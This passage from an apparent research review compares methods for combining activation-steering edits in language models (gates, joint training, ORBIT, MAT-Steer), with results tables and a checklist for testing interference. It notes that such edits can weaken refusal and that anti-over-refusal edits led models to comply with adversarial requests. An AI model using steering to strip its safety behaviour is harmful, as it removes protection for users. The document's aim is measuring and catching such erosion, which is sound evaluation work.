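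This helps explain why gates trained separately can fail together. If two gates each learn to erase their own direction, the combined edit subtracts the overlap twice. Changing the first gate's weights to

w₁ = −(u₁ − cu₂)/(1 − c²)

and the second gate's to match gives the joint erasure instead. The directions stay the same, but each gate now takes account of the other. Training the gates together can find corrections of this kind, including some for the responses of later layers.

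Gurgurov and colleagues tested 126 combinations of a language and a behaviour in nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The behaviours included formality, humour, truthfulness, bias, toxicity and refusal, each steered in both directions. Their score is the harmonic mean of success on each target and, in most cases, the relevance of the reply.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| ORBIT | 48.2 |
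| Constant addition | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Written instructions | 72.4 |
| Second gate trained with the first active | 78.3 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

The three kinds of gate use the same directions, so the comparison is good evidence that refitting and joint fitting help with steering as well as erasure. ORBIT did no better than addition here, so its advantage may be specific to the attributes originally chosen to test it.

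Joint training does not keep the edits separate. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average product of the two gates' strengths rose from 0.08 to 0.46, and the strengths had the same sign in only 39 percent of cases, down from 71 percent. The combined vector kept 79 percent of the sum of the separate lengths, up from 77 percent. The researchers interpret this as less cancellation, but the increase could also come from less equal strengths. Two perpendicular vectors keep 71 percent if they are equally long and 85 percent if one is five times as long as the other.

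The gates reduced the damage to general knowledge but did not eliminate it. Two unedited Llama models averaged 70.7 percent across four benchmarks, where guessing would give about 31 percent. With pairs of edits, the average was 63.9 percent for jointly trained gates and 41.6 percent for constant addition. With three edits, the averages were 61.2 and 39.2 percent.

Every triple combined a language, a style and one safety-related behaviour, so the researchers never stacked edits for truthfulness and refusal, or for bias and refusal. They also retrained the gates for each combination. This took only 60 examples and 32 steps, but it loses part of the original appeal of stacking, which was that each edit could be made once and reused in any combination.

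### Requirements and gaps

The table compares what each design needs beyond ordinary concept directions, and how widely its creators tested it.

| Design | Study | Extra fitting | Attributes edited at once | General ability measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric orthogonalisation | Bhandari and colleagues | None | One | Fluency only |
| Orthogonal coordinates | Ogasawara and colleagues | A range of strengths for each vector | Two or three | No |
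| ORBIT | Ghasemi and colleagues | One optional strength per combination | Up to five | Six short benchmarks |
| MAT-Steer | Nguyen and colleagues | Vectors and gates, trained together | Up to five | Fluency and answers about misleading texts |
| Contextual gates | Gurgurov and colleagues | Gates for each combination | Two or three | Four benchmarks |

All five need labelled examples to find the directions. Ghasemi and colleagues used up to 150 contrasting pairs per tone, while Gurgurov and colleagues used 1,800 texts per direction, plus the examples for the gates.

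None of these studies reports whether edits for other attributes weakened refusal. Gurgurov and colleagues measured refusal only for edits meant to change it. A method trained to improve truthfulness and reduce bias together is not trained to preserve refusal unless its training data include refusals. Even then, the model may comply with adversarial requests, as happened with the edits against over-refusal. A method could therefore reduce interference between the chosen attributes while weakening behaviour that nobody measured.

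### How to check a proposed stack

Suppose a developer wants to combine edits A and B. The following checks cover the main causes of interference found so far.

1. Test each edit alone. Score the unedited model, A and B on both targets, on ordinary and adversarial harmful requests, on harmless requests and on general knowledge. Include a lower strength and a higher one, because refusal can break down suddenly.
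2. Test both orders. Apply A then B, and B then A, and calculate y_AB − y_A − y_B + y₀ for every score. Two constant additions at the same point need only one order.
3. Test joint and refitted versions. Fit A and B together, then refit each with the other active. If this removes the interference, overlap where the edits act was probably the cause. If it doesn't, later layers may be responsible, and a test of representational independence can help find out which ones.
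4. Replace one edit with a random direction. For an addition, use several random vectors of the same length as B, to separate the effect of overlap from that of too strong a push. For an erasure, choose random directions that remove a similar amount from the activations, because most remove almost nothing.

The calculation in the second step combines four scores, so it needs more data than a single score does. If each score is a percentage near 50 from 500 independent prompts, its margin of error is about 4 points, while the margin for the interference is about 9 points. Using the same prompts for all four versions usually reduces the larger margin. With three or more edits, the developer also has to test the complete stack, because three vectors can interfere in ways that tests of pairs don't reveal.
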